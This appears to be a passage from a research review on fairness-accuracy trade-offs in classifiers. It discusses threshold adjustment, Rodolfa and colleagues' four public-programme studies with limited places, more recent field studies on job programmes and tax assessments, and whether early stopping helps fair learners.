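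He also shows that a classifier can score well on fairness and still be useless. On data from Lending Club, an online lender, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The adjustment brought the ratio to 0.97 by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, twice the actual default rate and ten times the model's original rate. The fairness requirement may have caused little of this change, because the tool also maximised balanced accuracy, which the original model did not. His accuracy figures, including a loss of 15.9 points for one model of law students, mix these two effects in the same way.

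Setting a different cut-off for each group may also be illegal. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) uses one cut-off for everybody because of legal limits on treating groups differently, and looks for the best single cut-off when resources are scarce. A lender subject to such limits cannot use the usual form of threshold adjustment, even if it performs well in benchmarks.

### Four public programmes with limited places

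Benchmarks reuse a few public data sets, so they are weak evidence of how much accuracy an organisation would lose in practice. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied three projects they had carried out with government agencies and a fourth they set up with public data.

| Project | Places available | Groups compared | p-value for the change in precision |
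|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail, Kansas | 500 people | Race and ethnicity | 0.84 |
| Safety inspections of apartment buildings, San Jose | Fewer than the 4,500 properties | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods | 0.47 |
| Support for students at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | 10,000 students | Students much older than their classmates, and others | 0.71 |
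| Help for classroom projects at risk of missing their funding goal, US | 1,000 projects | Poorer schools and others | 0.83 |

None of these programmes could reach everyone who needed help. Rodolfa and colleagues therefore measured accuracy by precision among the people selected, which is the share of available places that go to people who turn out to need them. This measures how well an agency is spending a fixed budget. Ordinary accuracy would be less informative because it would also count everyone the programme had no room for. With the number of places fixed, the two measures always rise and fall together, but by different amounts. If five fewer of the 500 people selected for outreach need it, precision falls by 1 percentage point. In a population of 10,000, that would add ten mistakes, and ordinary accuracy would fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

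To measure fairness, they compared the share of people in need in each group whom the programme would reach (equal opportunity). They equalised these shares by setting a separate cut-off for each group while keeping the total number of places fixed. To imitate real use, they chose the model and cut-offs on data from one period and tested them on data from a later one.

Before adjustment, the outreach model reached people in need about 50% more often if they were white, and the disparity in the school project was as high as 250%. The adjustment substantially reduced these disparities, and precision changed by at most 1 point in any project. The small size of these changes is better evidence than the high p-values, which alone would not prove that there was no loss, especially in the school project, where there were few periods to test. Across all the outreach models in one test period, precision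 fell by 0.06 points on average, or less than one person in 500.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss was so small because places were scarce. With few places, even the last people selected have a high risk, and so do the first people left out. Suppose the agency moves 20 of its 500 places from people with a 55% risk in one group to people with a 52% risk in another. It would expect to reach 0.6 fewer people in need, and precision would fall by 0.12 percentage points. The cut-offs might need bigger changes in a larger programme, or in one whose data were much less informative about one group. In the outreach project, however, precision was almost the same with and without the adjustment for every number of places the researchers tried.

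Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, used the same four projects to compare group cut-offs with other methods. They removed the protected attribute, resampled the training data in six ways, and trained models with a constraint on the gap. They also tried choosing or training a separate model for each group. Only group cut-offs removed the disparities consistently.

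### Field studies from 2025 and 2026

Two more recent studies also found that improving fairness reduced performance only slightly, though neither tested a binary classifier. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) used Swiss administrative records to assign unemployed people to training and support programmes. Adding fairness constraints reduced average employment chances only slightly, but a small average loss can include large losses for particular people. Some types of unemployed people gained and others lost, and most of these changes affected people who already had weak ties to the labour market.

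*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) examined property tax assessments in the US, where the model predicts a value instead of a category. Adding information about each property's neighbourhood could make assessments both more accurate and fairer, and the two gains occurred together in 96% of cases. Because the improvement came from better data, it shows that existing assessments could be better on both measures. It provides little evidence about how much accuracy would be lost by making a model fairer when it already uses all the available information.

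These field studies cover programmes that distribute help, job support and tax assessments. A bank that approves most applicants has no fixed number of places, and it might lose more accuracy by equalising approval rates than the agencies lost by equalising recall. Rodolfa and colleagues also used historical outcomes, so their figures exclude any effect of the adjusted selections on the people who received help.

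### Stopping time against the other controls

None of these studies compares stopping time, penalty weights and group cut-offs on the same data. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) comes closest. It describes an experiment on Brazilian exam records and US census data that trained a fair learner until its disparity fell below a set level, such as 10 or 5 points of demographic parity, and then adjusted the outputs. The combination occasionally did slightly better than either method alone, but its results were usually between the two. On these datasets, stopping a fair learner partway did not reliably produce better scores for the later adjustment.

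That differs from the result on CelebA, where Veldanda and colleagues found that stopping early reduced the error of a large network after threshold adjustment. A likely reason is that their network memorised its labels when training continued. Early stopping may help little where memorisation is not a problem.

The field projects offer some indirect evidence about choosing among saved models. Rodolfa and colleagues trained a wide range of models for the outreach project, and every one had a significant disparity before adjustment, so picking the fairest would still have left a significant disparity. Checkpoints from a single run would probably vary even less. The lender can instead set group cut-offs to meet a chosen limit, at least on the validation data, even if no checkpoint meets it.

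The case for early stopping is stronger when the lender cannot use group membership in decisions. The main alternative is then to change the penalty weight, which requires a new training run for each value. Researchers could test the two approaches by training networks at ten penalty weights, with several random seeds, and saving checkpoints throughout. They would then compare the best checkpoints from one run with the ten finished models, on new data and for equal computing time. Applying a separate cut-off for each group at every checkpoint would show whether the best stopping time changes when the lender can adjust the scores afterwards.
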